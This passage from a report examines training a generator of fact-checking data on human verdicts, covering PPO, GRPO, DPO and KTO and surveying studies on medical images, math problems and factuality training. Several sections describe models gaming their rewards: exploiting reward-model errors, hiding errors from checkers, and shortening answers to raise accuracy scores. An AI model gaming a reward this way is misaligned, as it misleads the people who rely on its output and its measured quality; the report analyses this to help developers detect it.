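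The other remedy is partial credit. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that began at 4% correct reached 10% with an all-or-nothing reward, and 92% when it also received credit for correct intermediate steps. Scores per criterion could provide partial credit for a generator whose items seldom meet every criterion. However, Clay and colleagues based their partial credit on a known solution to one problem, and a learned reward model would be much less accurate. In the quotation task, partial credit also left one set of models less exact than the all-or-nothing reward did, probably because near misses earned almost as much as exact quotations. So a developer may want to average the criterion scores early in training, when few items pass, and multiply them later.

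### Four training algorithms

The formula for the optimum gives no way of reaching it, since nobody can list every possible item and add up the probabilities. Developers use algorithms that approach it in small steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF. The generator writes a batch of items, the reward model scores them, and a further network, the value model, estimates the reward that was to be expected at each point in the text. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage, *A*. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, by maximising

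min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote the batch. The clip keeps ρ within a narrow range so that one batch can't change the generator too much. With ε at 0.2, a good token that started at 10% gets no further push from that batch once it passes 12%.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. The generator writes several items for the same prompt, and each item's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

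*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four claims about the footbridge score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the advantages are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences when a generator is already good. Four acceptable claims that score 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the differences are probably noise in the reward model. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division.

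Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the sampling. Its inventors rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward through the generator itself: *r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. In a comparison between two items from the same prompt, the *Z* terms cancel. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs:

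−log σ( β log(π(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₁)) − β log(π(*y*₂)/π_ref(*y*₂)) )

Here *y*₁ is the preferred item, *y*₂ is the other one, and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Training raises the preferred item's probability relative to the other's. *Human or Synthetic?* follows the common practice of first fine-tuning on the preferred outputs alone, then using the resulting model as the reference model for DPO.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that DPO needs two models in memory, while classic RLHF with PPO needs four. They add that DPO performs worse with noisy labels and with prompts unlike its training data. DPO can also lower the probability of both items in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to outputs outside the training data. For a data generator, those outputs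 would be claims that no checker has judged.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, works from single verdicts. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each item, let *s* be log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), and let *z*₀ be an estimate of how far the generator has drifted overall. The value of an item is

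λ_D × σ(β(*s* − *z*₀)) if people accepted it

λ_U × σ(β(*z*₀ − *s*)) if people rejected it

and training maximises the total. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the accepted items carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones. With 850 accepted and 150 rejected items and λ_D at 1, that puts λ_U between about 3.8 and 5.7.

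Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on chat data even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. A competent data generator would produce the opposite imbalance, with few bad examples. The recommended weights should handle that too, though this test doesn't show it. Items whose *s* lies far from *z*₀ have almost no effect on KTO training. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the generator from learning correct examples that are hard. To reduce this risk, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

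"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when people give a verdict on each output, and DPO when they choose between outputs and their choices are clean and consistent. Checking claims against a verification standard produces verdicts, so KTO is the natural candidate for a small trial. With KTO, as with basic DPO, the generator learns only from claims that people have judged. With PPO or GRPO, it can also learn from claims about thousands of other passages, scored by a reward model trained on the 2,000 verdicts, if that model is good enough.

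### Several parts, one verdict

Each part of a dataset item has its own function, unlike the parts of a chatbot's reply. Suppose the generator writes the claim "The bridge was over 25 years old when the flood struck", labelled as supported, along with the faulty reason about the reopening in 1961. If the standard covers reasons, checkers reject the item. GRPO then gives every token in the item the same negative advantage, so the generator becomes less likely to write the claim, even though the claim is good.

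The damage partly averages out, but only over many samples. The same kind of claim will also appear with sound reasons in accepted items, so only the faulty reason will be penalised consistently. PPO can target the penalty more precisely, because its value model may learn that the expected reward drops at the words "reopened in 1961". Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO penalises a whole output for a single mistake.

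The developer can avoid this by pairing items that have the same claim and label and differ only in the reasons that follow. The probabilities of the shared words then cancel in the DPO loss, and training changes only how the generator writes reasons. The developer can also score each criterion separately, so that a low score for the reason can apply only to the words of the reason.

Neither helps when the problem is that two parts of an item don't match. For example, the claim "The bridge was under 25 years old when the flood struck" is good when labeled "refuted", but not when labeled "supported". A checker can't say which part is wrong, because changing either would repair the item. In the simplest version of the footbridge task, the developer specifies the label in the request, so the generator can only improve by changing the claim.

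### Comparing across passages

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every claim about the Osk footbridge wouldn't change any predicted choice between them, so comparisons within passages can't determine how claims about the bridge rank against claims about a lease. The extra 5 doesn't change the optimum, because *Z* cancels it, and GRPO subtracts it with the group mean. But it matters if the developer keeps every item that scores above 0.8 or treats a rising average score as rising quality.

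Asking people to compare items from different passages wouldn't help much. The generator doesn't choose its passages, and a standard written for single items has no rule for deciding whether a passable claim from a difficult passage is better than a flawless claim from an easy one. Accept or reject verdicts avoid this problem because a predicted 90% chance of acceptance means the same thing for every passage.

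None of the three kinds of feedback depends on the rest of the dataset, so the twentieth claim with a wrong year gets as much reward as the first. The dataset can therefore become less varied even when every verdict is right. Only the divergence penalty limits repetition, by keeping the generator close to the reference model's variety.

### A reward model that falls behind

As training changes the generator, the reward model has to score less familiar items. Suppose 200 of the first 2,000 items contained invented facts and only ten contained bad comparisons of dates. After a round of training, the generator rarely invents facts but writes many more date comparisons. The reward model now has to score these comparisons after being trained on only ten bad ones.

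Even unlimited human verdicts on the old generator's outputs may not be enough to train the best new generator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that can't represent human judgment exactly will fit it best on outputs like those in its training data. Once the generator writes different outputs, a different fit would be best.

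The reward model has to be updated as the generator changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts it to the generator's current outputs during PPO, which sped up training and gave better results on a separate test. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the generator and updating the reward model, using outputs from before and after each update. Without the older preference data, the reward model got slightly worse, probably because it lost what it had learned earlier.

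Steps 5 and 6 of the loop take a more direct approach and collect new verdicts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a small instruction-following language model, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest or drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. Restarting the generator from its original version each time was also safe, whereas generators that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early damage. Most methods gained little after the third round, and in every variant the generator still slightly exploited the reward model's errors at the end.

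For the fact-checking data, this means paying for several rounds of human verdicts, perhaps three. These experiments may be an optimistic guide, because a larger reward model stood in for the human judges and applied the same preferences in every round. Tired checkers with two minutes per item may be less consistent.

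## Experiments that trained a data generator on judgments of quality

The closest experiment to a full trial of this loop generated images of cells rather than text. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) generated synthetic images of 16 types of bone marrow cell, which developers could use to train diagnostic classifiers. They used a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and requested a particular cell type each time. As with the labels in the fact-checking data, an image's label was correct only if the model had drawn the requested cell type.

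### A pathologist's verdicts on cell images

The generator learned from 2,048 real images, each 64 pixels square. Its images looked realistic, but many were biologically wrong, for example with a nucleus of the wrong shape for the cell type. An expert pathologist examined 3,936 of them against seven criteria and rejected any image that failed one. Sun and colleagues recorded only whether each image was accepted, because a full checklist would have taken too long. The pathologist accepted 1,484 images, or 38%.

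A reward model then learned to predict the verdict from the image and the requested cell type. To get more training examples without using more expert time, Sun and colleagues also assigned each real image a random cell type and marked the image implausible if the type was wrong. A developer could do the same with the footbridge data by reversing the labels of claims that checkers had accepted.

To fine-tune the generator, they minimised the sum of two terms:

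average of −*R*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) over synthetic images

λ × average of −log *p*(*x*) over real images

Here *R*(*x*) is an image's predicted plausibility, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the generator gives it, and λ sets the balance. The first term makes the generator imitate its own images in proportion to their predicted plausibility, so an image that scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1. The second term keeps the generator close to real images. (As printed, the formula weights images by predicted implausibility, presumably a slip in notation.)

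This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO make an item less likely if it scores below expectation, but this method only gives a bad image less weight in training. That is close to discarding the worst images and retraining on the rest.

A pathologist then judged 400 images from the original generator and 400 from the fine-tuned one, accepting 21% of the first set and 75% of the second. The acceptance rate rose for every cell type. In the first round of verdicts, though, the original generator's acceptance rate was 38%, and the drop to 21% is too large to be chance. Either the judge or the standard had become stricter. The pathologist presumably applied the same standard to both sets in the final comparison, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether the pathologist knew which images came from which generator.

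They also tested a downstream model, which few projects of this kind do. They trained a cell classifier on 128 images of each type and tested it on 512 real images. The F1 score in the table combines the share of images assigned to a type that belonged there and the share of images of that type that the classifier found.

| Training data for the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
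| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's verdicts | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, verdicts plus relabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real images | 79.0 |

The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked whether each image matched its requested type. It helped much less than feedback from the pathologist, who could reject an image that was recognisable but biologically wrong. In a test of this size, the three-point gap between the best synthetic data and real data could be due to chance, but the 15-point gain almost certainly isn't.

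Coverage also improved, which is more surprising because the pathologist had judged images one at a time and no criterion rewarded variety. Sun and colleagues measured coverage as the share of real images that have a synthetic image close by, and it rose from 57.0% to 84.6%. A likely reason is that implausible images resemble no real cell, so replacing them with plausible ones covers more of the real images. A text generator that already writes mostly acceptable items would gain less coverage this way.

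Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 10% of the verdicts, about 25 for each cell type. The classifier still improved markedly, and it improved further with 50% and 100%. So few verdicts were probably enough because the reward model used a network that could already recognise the cell types, so it had to learn only what the pathologist objected to.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect support for the second premise, that a reward model can predict people's verdicts on new items. Sun and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy. The verdicts came from very few experts, perhaps only one, so the reward model may have learned one person's habits. The images are also small and show a single kind of subject. A wrong nucleus is visible in the image, unlike the error in the claim about the bridge's age.

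In *Doctor Approved*, a later project on skin diseases, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed less work from the expert. A dermatologist wrote a five-point checklist for each disease, and GPT-4o made most of the judgments by applying it to pairs of generated images. The generator then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Adding its images to the real training data raised a classifier's accuracy on 20 skin conditions by 9.02%, and dermatologists' ratings of the images rose during training.

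### Replacing the expert with a formula

Das and colleagues removed the expert altogether when they trained their generator of artificial patient records, partly because they wanted a score cheap and fast enough to update the generator automatically. Their reward is

*s* − |*x* − *x̂*|

where *x* is a real patient's record, *x̂* is the artificial record made from it, and the bars stand for the total difference across all columns. The first term, *s*, is the record's data Shapley value, which measures how much it helps a model predict the chosen outcome. To find it exactly, one would add the record to every possible subset of the other artificial records, measure how much the predictor improves each time, average the gains for each size of subset, and then average across sizes.

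Suppose a predictor scores 0.50 with no records, 0.60 with either of two records, and 0.70 with both. Each record adds 0.10 whether it comes first or second, so its value is 0.10. If the two records are copies of each other, the predictor scores only 0.60 with both. Each record then adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.05. This reward therefore discourages repetition, unlike a verdict on a single item. The exact calculation becomes impossible with more than a few dozen records, so Das and colleagues use a faster approximation.

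They tested the method on four clinical trial datasets. The clearest gain was on melanoma data, where the mean squared error in predicting patients' breathing rate fell from 6.25 to 4.99. Real records gave 4.47. On the other three, they measured AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, less than it varied between test samples. For lung cancer, it reached 0.58, compared with 0.88 for real records. On two datasets, the artificial records did slightly better than the real ones, possibly because the generator had already learned from the patients in the test samples.

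*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) also trained a generator of patient records with PPO, rewarding it when another model classified its records as real. On hospital data, a predictor trained on the generator's records scored an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.906 for one trained on records from a diffusion model. These two projects show that reinforcement learning can train a data generator, but neither collected human verdicts, so they can't show whether a reward model learns them.

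### Text generators trained on human judgments

Four projects have trained text generators on human judgments. *EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) generates math word problems with worked solutions for American pupils in grades 3 to 5. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) generates questions a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) produces wrong answer options for computer science tests. *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) simulates a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise.

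| Project | Who judged | Number of judgments | Change after training | Downstream model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | 1,372 teachers | 3,012 problems, each judged by two or three teachers | Acceptance by an LLM judge rose from 63.9% to 81.0% | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Four experts | 572 questions | Reward model's score rose from 0.28 to 0.55 out of 3 | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Students, through their test answers | Hundreds of students for each of 444 questions | Test-takers chose the options 86 times, against 74 before preference training | None |
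| Liu and colleagues | Ten mental health professionals | 250 preferences | Not measured separately | None |

*EDUMATH* is the closest match to the proposal because only its math problems are complete items with a question and an answer, and only its teachers applied something like a verification standard.

### Teachers' verdicts on math problems

Christ and colleagues had a large model write the 3,012 problems and asked teachers whether each had one correct answer, had an accurate and readable solution, suited a classroom, and matched the requested topic and difficulty from Virginia's school standards. A problem had to pass on all four. Two teachers judged each problem, a third joined if they disagreed, and the majority decided. The teachers took about two minutes per problem on average. The group's earlier project, *MATHWELL* (2024), used a looser procedure, with one teacher judging most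 of the 3,234 problems.

The first two teachers gave the same overall verdict only 65.5% of the time. They agreed far more often on whether a problem was solvable (90.1%) than on the other three criteria (75% to 78%). Christ and colleagues then added an LLM, Gemma 3 27B, as a further check. It could reject a problem that the teachers had accepted, but it couldn't accept one that they had rejected. Just over half of the problems passed, 1,552 in total.

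They trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in two steps. First they trained it to imitate the accepted problems and about a thousand problems written by people, which raised its acceptance rate from 63.9% to 76.2%. Then they trained it with KTO on both accepted and rejected problems, which raised the rate to 81.0%. Imitation accounted for most of the gain, but the KTO step still removed a fifth of the remaining failures.

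These acceptance rates are based on judgments by Gemma 3 27B, the same LLM that had rejected some of the training problems. The generator was therefore trained partly on Gemma's judgments, which may have inflated the rates. Two members of the team checked Gemma's judgments by labelling 100 problems themselves. Their agreement with Gemma had an average kappa of 0.30, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.34. Christ and colleagues argue that the similarity of these values justifies trusting Gemma, but both values are low. Teachers did not judge a large sample of the trained generator's problems.

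The same verdicts were also used to train a small classifier to predict whether a problem would pass, which tests the second premise more directly. It classified about 79% of held-out problems correctly, compared with about 60% for always predicting acceptance. Its accuracy was higher than the rate at which two teachers agreed, but it was predicting a combined verdict from several teachers and Gemma, which is steadier than one teacher's opinion. Its data also included problems written by people, all of them acceptable, and it may have recognised some of those by their style.

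Christ and colleagues used the classifier to filter the trained generator's output, which raised acceptance from 81.0% to 85.9%. Filtering the output of Qwen 3 30B, a larger model that had not been trained on the verdicts, raised acceptance from 87.3% to 94.6%, the best result in the study. The filter removed over half of the larger model's failures but only a quarter of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained generator had already learned from the same verdicts to avoid the faults that the classifier could detect. This is only a guess, since the two generators also differ in other ways.

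Training didn't make the problems more alike. Their similarity score fell from 77.2 before training to 74.5 after training and filtering, close to the 73.6 for problems written by people. Along with the rise in coverage for the cell images, this suggests that learning from judgments of individual items doesn't necessarily make a dataset less varied, at least when the original generator is mediocre.

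In the larger of two trials with schoolchildren, 82 fourth graders did about as well on generated problems as on problems written by people, and preferred the generated ones, mostly because they liked the topics. The generated problems came from the filtered Qwen model rather than the one trained on teachers' verdicts.

### Reviewer questions, answer options and dialogues

Sharma and colleagues followed the RLHF procedure more fully. Experts read each paper and made three yes-or-no judgments about the question: whether it required real thought, drew on evidence in the paper, and concerned the paper's actual content. A reward model learned to predict these judgments, and the generator trained on that model's scores, using GRPO for the larger version.

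The reward model matched the experts 72% of the time, averaged over the criteria, compared with 53% for GPT-5, the best untrained model. The 72% is weaker than it looks because the experts usually answered no. The questions they judged came from human reviewers and three LLMs. If each source supplied a quarter of the questions, and its questions scored as they did in the published human ratings, a model that always answered no would have matched the experts about 75% of the time.

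The reward model does better on average scores than on single questions. It gave questions from OpenAI's o3 a mean score of 0.72 out of 3, compared with 0.80 from experts, and questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro a mean of 0.51, compared with 0.60. It may therefore rank generators well but judge single questions poorly, and training depends on its scores for single questions.

The 32-billion-parameter generator's score nearly doubled after training, but this gain is hard to interpret because the score came from the reward model it had trained against. Experts rated the trained version at 0.66, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro and far below human reviewers at 1.57. They did not rate the same model before training, so the effect of training on expert ratings is unknown. Even by the reward model's scores, the generator's output demanded more thought and addressed the paper's content better, but did not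 improve in its use of evidence.

Imitation worked for the math problems but barely helped here. When Sharma and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate real reviewers' questions, its score rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a model of the same size to 0.17. Perhaps imitation did better on the math problems because teachers had approved each example, whereas experts had not judged the reviewer questions one by one.

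A good wrong option, or distractor, is one that students pick, so Lee and colleagues used records from an online learning platform showing how often students had chosen each option. They trained a model to predict which of two options would attract more students. On 60 pairs, the model was right 70% of the time and two professors 71.7%. The model then ranked old and newly written options, and these rankings gave 7,613 pairs for DPO.

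In a test with 15 students and 40 questions, students chose the DPO version's options 86 times and GPT-4o's 45 times. But they chose options from the version without DPO 74 times, and a difference of 12 could easily be chance. Using students' choices as a reward also has a serious flaw, because the "wrong" option that tempts students most is one that is actually right, and their choices alone don't distinguish it from a good distractor. Lee and colleagues report that their generator sometimes writes invalid options and recommend that experts or a strong LLM review them.

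Once a generator is fairly good, two of its replies to the same prompt can be too similar to make a useful comparison. Liu and colleagues had this problem with their simulated client, whose replies fitted, on average, 96% of the symptoms and circumstances listed in its profile. To get clearer contrasts, they altered 30% of the profile, generated a reply from the altered version, and used it as the worse example. This gave them 1,933 pairs without human labelling. They added the experts' 250 preferences in a final round of DPO.

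Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then rated the finished model above two systems built on GPT-4o on all five measures, though not every difference was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues didn't test the stages separately, so the 250 expert preferences may have contributed little to the improvement. An automatic interviewer gave all three systems nearly the same high marks, so it missed most of the differences that the experts noticed.

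### Generators trained without human verdicts

Other recent projects train similar generators without asking people to judge the output. *CasePlay* (2026) trains a model to write medical exam questions from case reports. A second model, the solver, tries to answer each question several times, and the first model's reward is 1 − 2|*a* − 0.5|, where *a* is the share of correct answers. The reward is 1 for a question that the solver gets right half the time and 0.2 for one that it gets right 90% of the time. An ambiguous question could also receive a reward of 1 if the solver split its answers evenly between two defensible options. The solver also scores each question for quality against a rubric, which may catch some ambiguous questions, but the reward does not include any physician's judgment.

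*KT4EQG* (2026) trains a generator of practice exercises with reinforcement learning and evaluates it on a simulated student. A small LLM judges whether each exercise is solvable. For clinical notes, *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) bases the reward on how many facts from the doctor-patient conversation the note includes and how many of the note's statements the conversation supports. According to the paper, preference pairs work well for style but do less to keep notes factual.

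A developer who can manufacture bad examples can also do preference training without human verdicts. In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred output is an existing exam question of the requested difficulty, and the rejected one is a random question about the same passage. *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization* (2024) uses 2,500 pairs, each made up of a real tutoring question and a faulty one written by GPT-4. These methods teach a generator to avoid faults the developer anticipated, while human verdicts on the generator's own output can also reveal unexpected ones.

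### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained an LLM generator on expert verdicts and compared it with filtering at equal cost. None of the four text projects that used human judgments trained a downstream model on the generated items. Sun and colleagues did train one, but they didn't use their reward model to pick the best images from the original generator.

Christ and colleagues already have the quality judgments, the trained generator and the classifier, which are most of what such a comparison would need. They would still have to filter the untrained 12B model's output with the same classifier, count the resources used for training and for discarded problems, and have teachers judge samples from each version without knowing the source. Then they could train a separate small model on each set of problems and test all the models on problems written by people.

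## Which errors the training removes and which it hides

The third premise is that a generator that gets more approval also makes fewer errors. This holds for some errors but not others, depending on whether the generator could have written a correct item instead and whether the checker can tell that the item it wrote is wrong. None of the trials of trained text generators measured both approval and correctness, so the evidence below comes from theory and from models trained to write answers, biographies or programs.

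### One wrong label, four outcomes

The claim "The bridge was under 25 years old when the flood struck" is labelled as supported, but the Osk footbridge opened in 1931 and the flood came in 1958, so the bridge was at least 26. The developer had asked for a claim that the passage supports, so a correct item would have said "over 25 years old".

| | Checkers do the subtraction | Checkers skip the subtraction |
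|---|---|---|
| The generator has the flood's date | Training removes the error | Training ignores the error, or favours it if it reads better |
| The generator lacks the flood's date | Training swaps the claim for a vaguer one | Training rewards the most convincing guess |

Suppose first that the generator has the whole passage and usually subtracts correctly. Most of its samples will say "over 25", but some will say "under 25". If the standard requires checkers to write out the subtraction, they accept "over 25" and reject "under 25", and training makes the correct version more likely. If they skip the subtraction, they accept both. The two versions then earn about the same reward, and which becomes more common depends on chance features such as smoother wording.

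Suppose a script has dropped the flood's date from the generator's copy of the passage. Careful checkers, who have the full text, will reject the wrong guesses. The generator can't learn the date from these rejections, because the date is different for every passage, but it can learn to avoid dates. It might write "The bridge was already open when the flood struck", which is correct but much less useful. If the checkers are careless, the generator instead learns whatever style of guessing they accept.

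Real output mixes these cases. Suppose 60% of a generator's items are correct, 20% contain errors that checkers usually see, and 20% contain errors that they usually miss. Checkers accept 90% of the correct items, 10% of the visible errors and 90% of the hidden ones. If the reward is the chance of acceptance and β is 0.25, the formula for the best possible generator gives these shares:

| | Before training | After training |
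|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 74% |
| Visible errors | 20% | 1% |
| Hidden errors | 20% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 87% |
| Correct share of accepted items | 73% | 75% |

The generator makes fewer errors after training, but those that remain are much harder to catch. This is because training removed the visible errors and replaced some of them with hidden ones, not because any single error became more convincing. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise even as the generator improves, so a developer has to measure correctness separately. In this example, the accepted items hardly improve because checkers were already rejecting most of the visible errors.

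### Training for factual accuracy

Several projects have trained models under conditions close to the favourable case in the table. In these projects, an automatic fact-checker replaces the human and looks up nearly every claim, so most errors are visible.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten short biographies of each person from a small model. Another model split the biographies into individual claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. In every pair of biographies, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred example for DPO. With Llama 2 7B, wrong claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1.

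The researchers also hired people to fact-check the output of the older Llama 1 7B, which guards against gains that exist only in the automatic score. For biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the automatic score. For medical answers, the automatic score rose by 27 points and human-rated accuracy by 18, so perhaps a third of the automatic gain came from the model learning to suit the checker. The trained models also wrote in a drier style. GPT-4 rated the Llama 1 version as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, which would matter for a chatbot but hardly for a fact-checking dataset.

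The method selects among outputs the model already writes. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) show in *FLAME* what can happen when the preferred text contains facts the model doesn't know. Wikipedia supported 39.1% of the claims in biographies written by Llama 2 7B, and 55.4% when the model was given retrieved documents. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written without them. Without documents, the trained model's score fell to 23.5%, and wrong claims per biography rose from 22 to 35. When they instead ranked the model's own biographies by accuracy and trained on those, the score rose to 41.6%.

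This probably happened because the model couldn't learn hundreds of new facts from these examples, but could learn to write as if it knew them. A developer who has experts correct bad items and uses the corrections as preferred examples runs the same risk. The risk should be much smaller if the prompt includes the passage that supports the correction, because the generator can then learn to take the fact from the passage.

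Later work moved from DPO to reinforcement learning on fresh output, and ran into a different difficulty. A model can raise its accuracy by saying less, or by saying true things that nobody asked about. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early version of their model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward for an answer is

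*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

where *T* is the number of claims, *F* is the number that web searches support, and *W* is 1 if an LLM judges the answer better than one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six tests. The last column is how often another LLM preferred the answer to the original model's.

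| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding only accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers. Adding the quality term lowered accuracy slightly and kept the answers useful. DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the claims, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer, so their gains, unlike the 2023 results, are not supported by human fact-checking.

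In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the lost content more directly. For each question, two LLMs listed the points that a full answer should cover. The researchers could then set a reward for covering these points against a strict reward, which was 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Qwen3 4B.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of the listed points | Claims per answer |
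|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Strict support | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Coverage | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and quality | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but left them with less content. With a second model, answers shrank within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. They favour the mixed reward, which improves on the original model in both support and content. This is a sensible compromise for a chatbot, since a long answer with one unsupported sentence is still useful. But a wrong label makes a dataset item useless, so a developer of fact-checking data would lean towards the strict reward and need another way to stop the claims from becoming trivial.

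### When the generator doesn't know

The same experiment separates careless errors from those caused by missing knowledge. One test asked for biographies with and without the Wikipedia article in the prompt. With the article, the strict reward raised the share of fully supported answers from about 15% to 50%, averaged over two LLM judges. Without it, the share fell from about 10% before training to below 1% afterwards under every reward. The second model started at zero without the article and improved under every reward, but its largest gain, to about 28%, came as its answers shrank from about 13 claims to about four. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure without the article to what the models know about the people, which this training does not change.

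Larger models know more, but models differ greatly in whether they guess or decline when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, *AA-Omniscience*, for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led because it guessed less, while the OpenAI and xAI models behind it relied more on answering correctly. Models' knowledge has improved quickly since then, and Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% correct.

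Some current models seldom guess. Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly. The lowest rate it lists is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

The rate of guessing strongly affects a dataset's accuracy. Suppose a generator writes questions and answers from memory and knows the answer to 70% of them. If it guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. If it guesses wrongly on only 4% of the rest, fewer than 2% are wrong, and the dataset is about a fifth smaller. Abstaining does little harm in data generation because the developer can generate another item, whereas a user who gets no answer has lost something.

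The reward has to make abstaining worthwhile, and weak checking makes it less so. Suppose an accepted item scores 1, a rejected item −1 and an abstention 0. The generator then gains on average by guessing whenever the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If checkers accept 90% of correct items and 10% of wrong ones, guessing is better than abstaining only when the generator is more than 50% likely to be right. If they accept 65% of wrong items, guessing is better even when the generator is certain to be wrong. Providing a source passage avoids much of this problem, because the generator no longer has to remember the fact and the checker no longer has to look it up.

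### Training too hard against a reward model

Even if checkers see every error, the generator trains against a model of their verdicts, and that model makes mistakes. Over-optimization happens when training raises the reward by exploiting those mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and trained against smaller reward models that had learned from it. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

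The footbridge data can show why. Suppose 60% of the original generator's items are correct, and the reward model scores them 1.0. Nearly all the others are ordinary errors, which it scores 0.5. But one item in a thousand copies a sentence from the passage and changes a digit, such as "The Osk footbridge opened in 1913", labelled as supported. The copied wording looks faithful, so the reward model mistakenly scores these items 1.5. At each value of β, the best possible generator would produce the following:

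| β | Average reward | Correct items | Copied sentences with a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.80 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1.49 | 3% | 97% |

Light training reduces the common errors, which the reward model scores accurately. With heavier training, the LLM produces more of the rare faulty items that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The average reward rises throughout, so it gives the developer no reason to stop. Before training, only about one item in a sample of 1,000 would have had this kind of fault.

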